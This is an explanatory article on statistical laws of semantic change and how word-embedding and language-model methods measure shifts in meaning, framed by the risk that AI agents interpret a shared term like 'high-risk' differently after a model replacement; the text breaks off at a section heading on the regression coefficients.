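# Statistical laws of semantic change, the ageing of language models, and terms agreed between AI agents

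## Word meaning over time, and models that stop learning at a date

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or company. Agents often work together and give each other instructions in ordinary English. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, give the example of an agent that sets a policy and tells the agent carrying it out to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent applies "high-risk" to any concern and the second applies it only to severe ones, cases that the policy should catch go unflagged. No error message appears, because each agent follows the instruction as it interprets it.

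Suppose instead that the company has tested the two agents on several hundred cases, and they call the same ones high-risk. A year later it replaces the agent that does the flagging with a newer model but leaves the instruction unchanged. Will the new agent flag the same cases as the old one? Philosophers call the set of cases to which a term applies its extension, so this asks whether the extension of "high-risk" stays the same when the wording does.

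Linguists study semantic change, or how word meanings change over time, and since about 2010 they have had computer methods for measuring it on a large scale. Researchers who test language models have found, mostly without reference to the linguists' work, that the models often do worse on text written after their training data ends. Semantic change might explain this, since word meanings keep changing after a model stops learning, but whether it does depends on what each group measured.

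### How words change meaning

In the early twentieth century, "broadcast" meant to scatter, as a farmer scatters seed. From about 1920, with the arrival of radio, it moved towards its present sense of transmitting signals. "Awful" once meant "full of awe" and could describe something majestic; it now means terrible. "Gay" meant cheerful or showy, but came to refer to homosexuality from around 1950. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) use all three as test cases in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, with start dates estimated from the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

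In the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) describe some of the types of semantic change that linguists have listed. A word's meaning can narrow, as "meat" did when it went from food in general to edible flesh. It can also broaden, as with "dog", which comes from a Middle English word for one particular breed. Sometimes the things a word refers to change. "Car" referred to vehicles without motors until the automobile arrived, and people kept using the word.

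Kutuzov and colleagues also separate slow drift in a word's core meaning from quicker shifts in what people associate with it. "Syria" became associated with war after armed conflict began there, though the name still refers to the same country. "Gay" and "broadcast" took decades to change meaning, but a company may replace a model after a year. In that time, the two agents seem more at risk from a change in a word's associations, or in the kinds of cases people worry about, than from a change in its core meaning.

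Many words also have more than one meaning at the same time, which linguists call polysemy. "Cast" can mean to mould something, the actors in a play or the hard bandage on a broken arm. The meaning of "high-risk" varies in a smaller way. A bank uses it for a loan that may not be repaid, a hospital for a patient who may get worse, and a content moderator for a post that may do harm. Strictly, polysemy covers related senses, while unrelated words that share a spelling are homonyms, but Hamilton and colleagues count both. Polysemy is connected to semantic change because a new sense usually first appears alongside the old one. A word can therefore shift without anybody misusing it, as one sense becomes common and another rare.

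### Meaning as a list of numbers

A reader who doesn't know the word "holster" can make a good guess at its meaning after seeing it in fifty sentences beside "gun", "belt" and "draw". Linguists call this idea, that the words around a word carry information about its meaning, the distributional hypothesis. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to work by Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. It is useful here because a computer can count a word's neighbours without understanding them. If a corpus, meaning a large collection of text, is sorted by date, the computer can count them separately for each period.

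The counts make a word vector, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. In a made-up example with only two numbers, "broadcast" occurs 10 times near "seed" and never near "radio" in an old corpus, so its vector is (10, 0). In a newer corpus it occurs 6 times near "seed" and 8 times near "radio", so its vector is (6, 8). On a graph, the old vector is a horizontal arrow and the new one points steeply upwards.

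To compare the arrows, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results, then divide by the lengths of the two arrows, which are both 10 here:

cosine = (10 × 6 + 0 × 8) / (10 × 10) = 0.6

Cosine distance is one minus this figure, so 0.4. Two vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. If "broadcast" later lost its farming sense and its vector became (0, 10), its distance from the old vector would be 1. The length of the vectors doesn't affect the distance. A corpus twice the size might give (20, 0) instead of (10, 0), and the distance between those two is 0, as it should be, because appearing more often doesn't change a word's meaning.

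Real vectors are longer. Hamilton and colleagues looked at the four words on either side of each word, and in two of their three methods they compressed this information into 300 numbers. None of those numbers stands for "seed" or "radio" any more, but the angle between vectors can still be used to compare words.

A word's neighbours are only evidence of its meaning, though. When the same researchers listed the words whose vectors had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s, one of their methods put "male" in the top ten. The word had kept its meaning but gained new neighbours because people had started to use it in discussions of gender equality. A large distance shows that a word's neighbours have changed, but someone still has to work out why.

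### Models that stop learning at a date

A language model also learns from the contexts of words, but its task is to assign a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After "the farmer sowed the", a good model gives "seed" a high probability and "parliament" a very low one. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

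The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in current systems are billions of numbers. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when they run the model over an enormous corpus and, at each step, adjust the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to questions or moderation decisions that a company wants the model to copy.

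Then the nudging stops. When people use the finished model, the computer reads the weights and leaves them as they are. A user can paste in this morning's news, or a search tool can fetch it, and the model can draw on that text while it is in front of it, but none of it goes into the weights. Developers could in principle go on training a model every day. Training costs money, however, and each round can disturb behaviour that they have already checked, so they tend to release updates at intervals. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains no text, or almost none. (The "almost" is there because fine-tuning examples are often newer than the pretraining corpus.)

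Human speakers don't stop learning at a set date. Somebody who learned "broadcast" on a farm in 1910 as a word for scattering seed could pick up the radio sense in the 1920s by listening to other people. A model whose training data ended in 1910 would keep the farming sense until its developers trained it again or replaced it.

Researchers often test how well a model copes with a text by its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts it, so higher is worse. For a text of N tokens,

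perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Say a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together these make 1/64, the cube root of which is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Now say the third token is a surprise and gets 1/1,000 instead of 1/8. The product falls to 1/8,000, the cube root to 1/20, and the perplexity rises to 20.

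One unexpected word can raise a model's perplexity, and a text about radio would contain many words that a model trained on text up to 1910 would not predict. But the name of a politician who was unknown in 1910 would be just as unexpected. Perplexity doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a rise in perplexity on newer text is, by itself, weak evidence that any word has changed its meaning.

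An old model and its replacement can also differ in more than the date. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents can come to use terms differently even when they start from the same saved copy of a model, because of later fine-tuning, separate updates or different system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every conversation). So if the new agent flags more cases as "high-risk" than the old one did, the English meaning of the phrase may not have changed. A few thousand fine-tuning examples from cautious moderators might be enough to cause the increase.

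### Which words change, and how fast

A company that wanted its agents to agree on stable terms would want to know which words tend to change meaning, a question linguists were asking long before there were computers. In *Essai de sémantique* (1897), the French linguist Michel Bréal attributed much of this change to groups of people borrowing words from each other. For example, medieval druggists used the Latin *species*, "kind", for the four kinds of ingredient they sold: saffron, cloves, cinnamon and nutmeg. When the word came back into common French, it meant spices. Bréal thought abstract words were especially likely to change, since they pass from the person who coined them to many people who did not. He also gave the classic account of polysemy, in which a word gains a new sense while keeping the old one, and listeners use context to choose between them. *Aux origines de la notion de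 polysémie en français* (Courbon, 2020) shows that Bréal did not coin the term, since the orientalist Joseph Halévy was already using it for cuneiform signs in the 1870s.

Later writers often credit Bréal with a more specific claim. Hamilton and colleagues quote a modern version, that "words become semantically extended by being used in diverse contexts", and say that the idea goes back to him. This fairly reflects his general outlook but simplifies his account. Bréal attributed the widening of meanings to historical events. The Latin *pecunia* first meant wealth in cattle, and Romans kept the word when their wealth no longer consisted of herds. The passage closest to the modern claim is about grammar. He argued that French *plus* needed long use in varied combinations before it could lose its own meaning and serve simply to form comparatives. He also worked from examples, which cannot establish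 a rate of change.

In 2007, *Nature* published two papers in the same issue on word frequency and the rate of language change. Lieberman, Michel and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language*, followed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English and are still in use. Of these, 145 were irregular in Middle English and 98 are irregular today; "help" and "laugh" are among those that now take "-ed". Rare verbs became regular much sooner. In the rarest group 91% have become regular, against 10% in the group that includes "begin" and "break", while "be" and "have" are still irregular. The fitted rule is that a verb used 100 times less often becomes regular 10 times as fast. The team had to use modern frequencies in place of medieval ones, because no adequate corpus of Old English exists, but they compared 50 verbs with a collection of Middle English texts and only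 five had changed in frequency by more than a factor of ten. Verbs can also become irregular. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, a later study of English verbs, reports that "smell" is becoming regular and "quit" is becoming irregular.

The companion paper, by Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), was about vocabulary. Some meanings keep the same word for thousands of years, while others often get a new one. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* gives the standard example, which is that the words for "two" share an ancestor in all the Indo-European languages, whereas the words for "bird" have changed more often. According to the 2007 paper, the difference is due to frequency of use, and common words last longer.

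The link between how often a word is used and how slowly it changes has held up fairly well for basic vocabulary. FORRT's replication record for *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history* lists one successful replication, in which two of the original researchers found that the words for one to five also last unusually long in the Bantu and Austronesian languages. Rácz, Passmore and colleagues (2019), in *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms*, found an even stronger link for family words. The effect looks smaller on a broader list. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* scored more than a thousand Latin words by how much they had changed on the way to Spanish, did the same for Greek, and found only a weak negative correlation between frequency and change.

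All of this concerns the forms of words. A verb that goes from irregular to regular keeps its meaning. In studies of vocabulary replacement, researchers hold a meaning fixed and count how often a new word takes it over. *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* uses the example of "dog", which replaced the Old English *hund* as the general name for the animal. Both words also changed meaning, as "dog" widened from one breed to all of them and *hund* narrowed to the modern "hound". Vocabulary replacement and change of meaning can therefore happen together, but a rate for one is not a rate for the other.

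The 2007 papers did not study cases like the agents', in which the words "high-risk" stay fixed and only their meaning can change. Frequent use protects verb endings from change, but it might not protect meanings, because in some sound changes, such as the weakening of consonants, common words change first. Hamilton and colleagues therefore treated the effect of frequency on meaning as an open question and studied it using two centuries of printed books.

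## How the movement of a word's meaning is measured

To find out whether common words change meaning more slowly, Hamilton and colleagues measured how far each word's meaning had moved. They sorted books by decade, built word vectors from each decade's text and aligned the vectors across decades. They defined a word's semantic displacement as the cosine distance between its vector in one decade and its vector in a later one.

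### Turning a decade of text into vectors

Five of the six corpora come from Google Books. The largest holds about 850 billion words of English from 1800 to 1999. The others cover English fiction, French, German and Chinese, though the Chinese books are usable only from 1950. Google's scans cover roughly 6% of all books ever published, but they are not balanced, so the mix of books shifts from decade to decade. The sixth corpus, the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), has only 410 million words, from 1810 to 2009, but it is balanced by genre.

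The team built vectors in three ways and compared the results. The simplest is PPMI, short for positive pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a possible neighbour c,

PPMI(w, c) = max( log[ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] − α, 0 )

Here p(w, c) is how often the two words occur together, as a share of all pairs of neighbours in the text, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares for each word separately. If the words were unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal, so the fraction is how many times as often they occur together as chance predicts. For example, if "broadcast" and "radio" occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 3.0. Subtracting α, which the team set to the logarithm of 5 (about 1.6), gives an entry of about 1.4. A pair that occurs together only three times as often as chance predicts would get a negative entry, which the formula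 replaces with 0. The vector for "broadcast" is the row of these entries, one for every possible neighbour.

PPMI is unreliable for rare words. If two words are expected to occur together 0.1 times by chance and they occur together once, their score reflects ten times the chance rate, based on a single sentence.

The second method compresses the PPMI table by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation that splits a table M into three others:

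M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ, and the vector for word i is row i of U Σ^γ

The columns for "radio", "wireless" and "transmitter" would have high and low values for much the same words, so one combined column can replace all three with little loss. SVD finds the 300 combined columns that preserve as much of the table as possible. Σ holds the importance of each combined column, and γ, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how much that importance counts. The compression also smooths out some of the one-off coincidences that distort PPMI scores.

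Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the third method, belongs to the word2vec family of programs. It learns by prediction and never builds a table of counts. Each word has two lists of 300 numbers, **w** for its role as the word in question and **c** for its role as a neighbour, and the program adjusts them so that

p(c | w) ∝ exp( **w** · **c** )

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as in the cosine, and the formula means that the larger this sum is, the more likely c is to appear near w. When the program finds "broadcast" next to "radio", it adjusts their vectors so that this sum grows. It then draws a few words at random, such as "parliament", and adjusts the vectors so that their sums with "broadcast" shrink. These random words, called negative samples, save the computer from checking the whole vocabulary at every step. For each new decade, the program started from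 the previous decade's vectors.

### Bringing the decades into line

PPMI vectors from different decades are directly comparable because each column stands for the same context word, such as "radio", in both. The 300 numbers in an SVD or SGNS vector have no such labels. Both methods determine the angles between words within a decade, but the orientation of the whole arrangement is arbitrary, like a map that can be drawn with north at the top or at the left.

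A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how badly this can go wrong. Between the 1910s and the 1920s, "seed", "corn" and "king" keep their meanings and only "broadcast" changes, but the 1920s space is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the 1910s space.

| Word | 1910s | 1920s | Distance before alignment | 1920s, turned back | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
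| corn | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| king | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| broadcast | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 |

Before alignment, the three unchanged words each have a distance of 1, and "broadcast" looks like the most stable word in the language. After the 1920s vectors are aligned, the unchanged words have a distance of 0 and only "broadcast" has moved.

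Nobody tells the computer that the turn was 90 degrees, so it has to work out the best one. Hamilton and colleagues used a method called orthogonal Procrustes:

R = the Q that minimises ‖ Q W(t) − W(t+1) ‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W(t) is the table of all word vectors for one decade, and W(t+1) is the table for the next. Q is a rotation of the whole space, possibly with a reflection. Because QᵀQ = I, Q cannot stretch or squash the space, so the angles between words within a decade stay the same. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared distances between each word's rotated vector and its vector in the next decade. R is the Q that makes this quantity smallest, and it can be found exactly with one more SVD.

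The method works only if most words keep their meanings. With just the four words in the table, the change in "broadcast" would shift the best-fitting rotation from 90 degrees to about 77, and the unchanged words would seem to have moved a little. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, one changed word has almost no effect, but a general change in the kind of books in the corpus could still affect the fit.

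Once the decades' vector spaces are aligned, a word's rate of change is how far its vector moves from one decade to the next. A researcher who has a particular change in mind can skip the alignment and follow the angle between two words, such as "gay" and "lesbian", from decade to decade. The angle within each decade doesn't depend on how that decade's space is rotated.

### Checks against known shifts

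Hamilton and colleagues followed such angles to test whether the vectors capture changes that linguists had already documented. They took nine words, including the three from the *Oxford English Dictionary* mentioned earlier, and listed the words that each should have moved towards or away from. "Gay" should have moved towards "homosexual" and "lesbian" and away from "happy" and "showy". This gave 28 pairs, which they call the 28 known shifts. They computed the Spearman correlation between each pair's similarity and time. Spearman correlation compares two orderings and runs from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A pair that should have moved together should have a positive correlation. They also counted the statistically significant trends, meaning those for which chance would produce a trend at least as strong less than 5%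 of the time.

The top-ten list that included "male" came from a harder test. The team used each method to list the ten words whose meanings had moved furthest in English fiction, then checked each word against dictionaries and earlier studies.

| Method | Full English: right direction | Full English: significant | COHA: right direction | COHA: significant | Genuine shifts in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
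| PPMI | 77.1% | 51.9% | 85.7% | 52.4% | 10% |
| SVD | 92.6% | 81.5% | 95.8% | 62.5% | 40% |
| SGNS | 100.0% | 88.9% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 70% |

Guessing would get about half the directions right, so all three methods detect some real change. SGNS does best on the huge corpus but loses much of its advantage on COHA, where half of its trends are too weak to tell from chance. These are corrected figures; earlier versions of the paper gave higher ones, partly because they used a wrong start date for "gay" and left out too many rare words. The first test doesn't measure false alarms, because every pair in it was a shift that had really happened.

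The top-ten lists contain false alarms. PPMI's list consists of words like "know", "got", "think" and "would", and the researchers judged only one of the ten a genuine shift. "Know" occurs in different contexts in the 1990s because the style of fiction has changed, not because the word's meaning has. SVD and SGNS produced better examples. "Headed" went from describing the top of something to describing a direction of travel, and "wanting" went from "lacking", as in "the education system is wanting", to "desiring".

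Other words on these lists moved because some of Google's fiction scans include book covers with advertisements on them, which gave "special", "cover" and "romance" new neighbours. The researchers found no change in the meaning of any of the three, and they call such cases corpus artefacts. They had chosen fiction because scientific terms filled the list for the full English collection, where the mix of books had changed. The 70% for SGNS therefore comes from a corpus they had picked as cleaner for this purpose. It is also based on ten words, which the researchers judged themselves, and the difference between SGNS and SVD is three words.

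### One vector for each occurrence

All three methods give a word a single vector per decade, however many senses it has. "Cell" can mean a room in a prison or a unit of living tissue, and its vector ends up somewhere between the two, matching neither. Newer language models such as Google's BERT use the words on both sides of each occurrence to compute a separate vector for it. "Cell" then gets different vectors in "he walked back to his cell" and "a skin cell."

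*Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2022) plots about 7,500 occurrences of "cell" in American English from the 1960s to the 2000s, using vectors from ELMo, an older model of the same general kind. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s the points form two loose groups. The researchers read a sample of sentences from each and found that one group was about prisons and the other about biology. In the 2000s a third group appears, almost all of it about mobile phones. Because each occurrence has its own vector, a researcher can go back to the sentences and see why "cell" moved, whereas old-style vectors would show only that it had.

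To rank words by change, though, researchers still need to turn two clouds of points into one number. Prototype distance (PRT) averages the vectors in each period and takes the cosine distance between the two averages. Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every early occurrence with every late one and averages the distances:

APD = (1 / (n × m)) × Σ d(a, b), over all n early occurrences a and all m late occurrences b

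where d is the cosine distance. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a word has one sense with the vector (1, 0) and another with the vector (0, 1). In the early period both of its occurrences have the first sense, and in the late period there is one of each. The four distances between early and late occurrences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so APD is 0.5, while PRT is about 0.3. Now take a word that has one occurrence of each sense in both periods. It hasn't changed, and PRT correctly gives 0. But the four distances are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so APD is again 0.5. APD can't tell a word that gains a second sense from a word that has had two all along.

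Kutuzov and colleagues had this problem even though they averaged the two measures. "Cell", which gained one of the clearest new senses in recent English, scored 0.695 between the 1990s and the 2000s. That was the highest score in its history, but slightly below the average of about 0.70 for all 690 words they examined. The highest score overall, 0.794, went to "banish" between the 1980s and the 1990s, which they list among their problematic cases. They conclude that these models confuse a change of sense with a change in how varied a word's contexts are.

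### Scores against human ratings

Nine words were too few to compare methods properly, so in 2020 researchers set up a shared test, SemEval-2020 Task 1, for which 33 teams entered 186 systems. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The organisers chose 37 English words, 48 German, 40 Latin and 31 Swedish, some of them because historical dictionaries suggested their meanings had changed, and split the texts for each language into an earlier and a later period. Annotators then read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely related the two uses were. A program used these ratings to group the uses into senses, and a word's official score depends on how much the shares of its senses differ between the two periods. In the main task, each system ranks the words by change and is scored by the Spearman correlation between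 its ranking and the official one.

Hamilton's kind of vector, word2vec with Procrustes alignment, does poorly here. Kutuzov and colleagues report that it scores only 0.285 on the English words, against 0.546 for BERT with APD. Part of the reason is probably that the corpora are small, with 6 to 7 million English words for each period. SGNS had already lost much of its accuracy when Hamilton's team moved from Google Books to the smaller COHA, which is still far larger than these corpora.

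The biggest improvement since then came from XL-LEXEME, a 2023 multilingual model that was trained further to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scores 0.757 on the English words, according to *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026), and a 2024 system called SDML scores 0.774. Methods without this extra training score lower. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) ranks words by the situations they occur in (who does what to whom) and gets 0.306, compared with 0.022 for the simple counting baseline.

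Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, tested several models under the same conditions on eight languages. XL-LEXEME with APD averaged 0.751 and BERT 0.449. On English, XL-LEXEME scored 0.886, well above the usual 0.757, probably partly because they gave it only the sentences that the annotators had rated, not the whole corpus. On Latin it scored 0.231. They suspect that the Latin ratings are less reliable, because the organisers found so few qualified annotators that each word had only one.

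Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, report a lower average for XL-LEXEME with APD, 0.635 over seven languages. Part of the gap may come from their leaving out Russian, on which the model does well. They also propose a measure that pairs each early occurrence with a similar late one, uses each occurrence only once, and averages the distances within the pairs. In the example above, it gives 0 for the word that had two senses all along and 0.5 for the word that gained one. This measure raises the average to 0.694 when the vectors are compressed first.

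General-purpose chat models can also measure changes in word meaning. Periti and Tahmasebi asked GPT-4 to rate English sentence pairs as a human annotator would, and the resulting ranking scored 0.818, against 0.801 for XL-LEXEME on the same pairs. They saw no reason to pay for GPT-4 when a much smaller free model did about as well. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes another use, in which a generative model writes example sentences for each historical sense of a word and an encoder such as BERT measures the change.

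Small differences between these scores, such as 0.757 against 0.774, mean little because the test has only 37 English words. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that with so few words, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.71. The ratings are also imperfect. Agreement among the English annotators was only about 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The organisers' software mislabelled some of the text, for example treating "landing" in "without landing" as the noun "land", one of the test words. In German, "Seminar" is officially rated as unchanged, although Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had moved from a university department to a course.

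### False alarms in a whole vocabulary

Finding out which words are changing requires searching a whole vocabulary, not just a list of 37 candidates. In *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) used several BERT-based methods to rank nearly a whole vocabulary, leaving out very common and very rare words, whose scores are unreliable. They removed proper names from the rankings and had people check the top 15 words from each method. In the SemEval texts, which the organisers had selected with known changes in mind, 11 to 14 of the 15 had changed. In all posts on a Liverpool football forum from 2011–2013 and 2017, only 3 to 8 had.

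The names they removed had been a common source of error. Fernando Torres left Liverpool for Chelsea and later moved to Atlético Madrid. The words around "Torres" changed with each move, but the name still refers to the same man. Other false alarms came from words that kept one meaning but occurred in varied contexts. Corrections for frequency, which some researchers recommend, raised the share of genuine changes for some methods and lowered it for others.

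The forum covers a few years, which is closer to the time between two versions of an AI model than a century of novels is. *Detecting Subtle Sense Shift with Polysemy-Aware Trends* (Herman and Rychlý, 2026) covers a still shorter period, May 2023 to May 2025, using 12 billion words of English web text and about 1 billion of Czech. Its program sorts each word's occurrences into up to ten senses, tracks each sense's monthly share and flags the senses with a steady trend. A linguist then judged the top 100 words from each of six versions of the method, and found 22 to 28 of every 100 English words worth a lexicographer's attention, and 49 to 54 of every 100 Czech words.

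Among the English hits was "rag", which gained a sense at the end of 2024 as an abbreviation of "retrieval-augmented generation", a technique in which a language model answers using documents found by a search tool. "Whale" had come to mean a powerful investor. The false alarms resemble the advertisements on Hamilton's book covers. "Fertilizer" had become more common in stock-market news, and "signup" in text about fantasy football, which was new to the corpus. Herman and Rychlý attribute the lower English figure to spam and to the number of sources they had added over the period. They also checked a sample of 500 words that the program had not flagged and found no shifts among them. A single linguist made all the judgements about the flagged words.

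## The two proposed laws: frequent words change slowly, words with many senses change fast

Hamilton and colleagues used comparable word vectors for every decade to propose two laws. According to the law of conformity, the more often people use a word, the more slowly its meaning changes. According to the law of innovation, if two words are equally common, the one with more senses changes faster.

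The law that words with many senses change faster holds among equally common words. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky omit this condition on *HistWords*, the website where they released their data, and write simply that words with many meanings change at faster rates. In their paper, words with more senses change more slowly unless frequency is controlled for.

Hamilton and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in Berlin in August 2016, with results based on SVD vectors. They later revised the results to use SGNS vectors instead.

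### One word, two decades

In the revised analysis, each data point covers one word over two consecutive decades. One data point for "broadcast" combines its frequency and apparent number of senses in the 1920s with how far its vector had moved by the 1930s. The next data point starts in the 1930s. Frequency and number of senses always come from the earlier decade, so the analysis tests whether they predict the change that follows.

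The researchers excluded stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". They also excluded any word that did not occur more than 500 times in both decades, because rarer words give too little evidence. This threshold is much stricter in a small corpus. COHA averages about 20 million words per decade, so a word must occur more than about 25 times per million words to pass. The full Google collection averages more than 40 billion words per decade, so a word that occurs once in 80 million words would pass. However, the researchers calculated the score for number of senses only for the 10,000 most common words in each language, excluding stop words, and a word without a score can't be included in the analysis.

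They also skipped the first four decades of each corpus, because the earliest vectors have no previous decade to start from and need time to settle. For Google's English books this leaves the changes from the 1840s to the 1990s, which fits the 150 years mentioned on the *HistWords* site. The usable Chinese books start in 1950, so the same rule would leave at most one pair of decades, the 1980s and the 1990s. The researchers don't mention an exception for Chinese. If they made none, the Chinese result depends on that one pair.

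They did the analysis seven times: on French, German and Chinese books, on all English books, on English fiction, and twice on COHA. The first COHA analysis treated "run", "runs" and "ran" as separate words, and the other counted them as one.

### The regression

A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others, with coefficients chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. Here the formula predicts change in meaning. Before fitting it, the researchers took the logarithm of every distance and normalised the results by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Suppose the average log distance corresponds to a distance of 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A word that moved by 0.4 then scores about 1.4, meaning that its log distance is 1.4 standard deviations above average.

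The formula is

Δ̃(w, t) = β_f log f(w, t) + β_d log d(w, t) + β_t + z_w + ε(w, t)

where:

- Δ̃(w, t) is the normalised score for word w from decade t to the next;
- f(w, t) is the word's frequency in decade t, and β_f is the coefficient for frequency, which is negative if common words change less;
- d(w, t) is the word's polysemy score in decade t, and β_d is its coefficient, which is positive if words with more senses change more;
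- β_t is a constant for each decade;
- z_w is a constant for each word;
- ε(w, t) is whatever the rest of the formula fails to predict.

The decade constants β_t account for decades when nearly every word seems to move, for example because the mix of books changes. They also mean it doesn't matter whether f is a count or a share of all words, since dividing every count by the decade's total shifts log f by the same amount for every word, and β_t absorbs the shift.

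The word constants, z_w, account for repeated measurements of the same word. "Gay" may move more than its frequency predicts decade after decade, so fifteen measurements of it are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence. Without z_w, the analysis would count them as independent and make the results look more certain than they are. The formula treats the word constants as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so statisticians call z_w a random intercept and the formula a mixed model.

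The coefficient for frequency combines two comparisons. One is between different words in the same decade, such as "house" and "holster". The other is between decades when people used the same word more and decades when they used it less. A company choosing a word for an instruction would care about the first comparison, but the single coefficient doesn't separate the two.

They summarise the result as a scaling relation:

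Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^β_f × d(w)^β_d

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Δ(w) is how far the word moves from one decade to the next. The relation follows from the regression because a straight line between two logarithms is a power law between the original quantities. If β_f were −0.5, a word 100 times as common would move a tenth as far (100^−0.5 = 1/10). Because of the normalisation, though, the regression coefficients are not the exponents in this relation, as the worked example below shows.

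### A score for the number of senses

Counting a word's senses is difficult because dictionaries differ on how many it has. The researchers instead measured how varied a word's contexts are, which they call contextual diversity, and used this as a stand-in for polysemy.

They first built a network of words, connecting two words if these occur together more often than chance predicts, according to PPMI. For each word, they then looked at the words connected to it and worked out what share of these are connected to each other:

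d(w) = − (pairs of w's neighbours that are connected to each other) / (all pairs of w's neighbours)

The share is called the local clustering coefficient, and the score is minus this share, so it rises as the neighbours become less connected. If the neighbours of "holster" are "gun", "belt", "leather" and "sheriff", and four of the six pairs are connected, the share is 4/6 and the score is about −0.67. If the neighbours of "cell" are "prisoner", "guard", "membrane" and "nucleus", only two of the six pairs are connected, "prisoner" with "guard" and "membrane" with "nucleus", because no prison word is connected to a biology word. The score is then about −0.33, which is higher, so "cell" counts as more polysemous.

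In English fiction, "holster" is among the ten lowest-scoring words, along with "postage", "photocopying" and "sweater". The ten highest are "yet", "always", "even", "little", "called", "also", "sometimes", "great", "still" and "quite". A few of these have several senses. "Still", for example, can mean motionless, up to now, or a device for making whisky. But "also" has more or less one sense, and it scores highly because it fits into a sentence about anything. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is "slightly biased" towards such words, but they point out that it is easy to interpret and that variants of it correlate with the number of senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

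They therefore tested whether words used in varied contexts change faster. This is close to the claim about "diverse contexts" that they trace back to Bréal, but not quite the same as a claim about number of senses. They also chose not to control for part of speech. Adverbs occur in more varied contexts than nouns, so some of the effect could be a difference between the two. The results don't establish that a noun with five senses changes faster than an equally common noun with two.

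The formula also can't be used as written, because the regression takes the logarithm of a score that lies between −1 and 0, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. In an appendix, the researchers add that they subtracted each year's median score because the median shifted as the corpus changed in size. If they did this before taking logarithms, about half of the scores would still be negative. Most likely they took the logarithm of the share and put the minus sign in front of the result. Subtracting the median afterwards would then not affect the fit, since the decade constants would have absorbed the difference anyway.

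Hamilton and colleagues don't confirm this in the paper. In their notes on the released data, they explain only that the scores measure how clustered a word's neighbours are, and Hamilton's guide to the code doesn't mention the step. Someone would have to check the analysis scripts to find out.

### Why frequency has to be held constant

Common words tend to occur in more varied contexts than rare ones. The correlation between the polysemy score and frequency ranged from 0.45 to 0.8, depending on the corpus. If common words also change more slowly, a simple comparison of how fast words with high and low polysemy scores change will mostly reflect their difference in frequency.

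A made-up set of 100 words shows how this can hide an effect.

| Words | Number of words | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, similar contexts | 40 | 0.30 |
| Rare, varied contexts | 10 | 0.40 |
| Common, similar contexts | 10 | 0.10 |
| Common, varied contexts | 40 | 0.20 |

Words with varied contexts move further than other words, both among the rare words (0.40 against 0.30) and among the common words (0.20 against 0.10). But if we ignore frequency, the 50 words with varied contexts look slightly more stable, averaging 0.24 against 0.26 for the other 50. This is because most words with varied contexts are common, and common words move less.

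Hamilton and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. The regression accounts for it by estimating both coefficients together, so that β_d describes the effect of polysemy among words of equal frequency. This works well only if the formula describes the effect of frequency correctly. With a correlation as high as 0.8, few words are common without also being varied in use, so a small error in the frequency term could bias the coefficient for polysemy.

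### The coefficients

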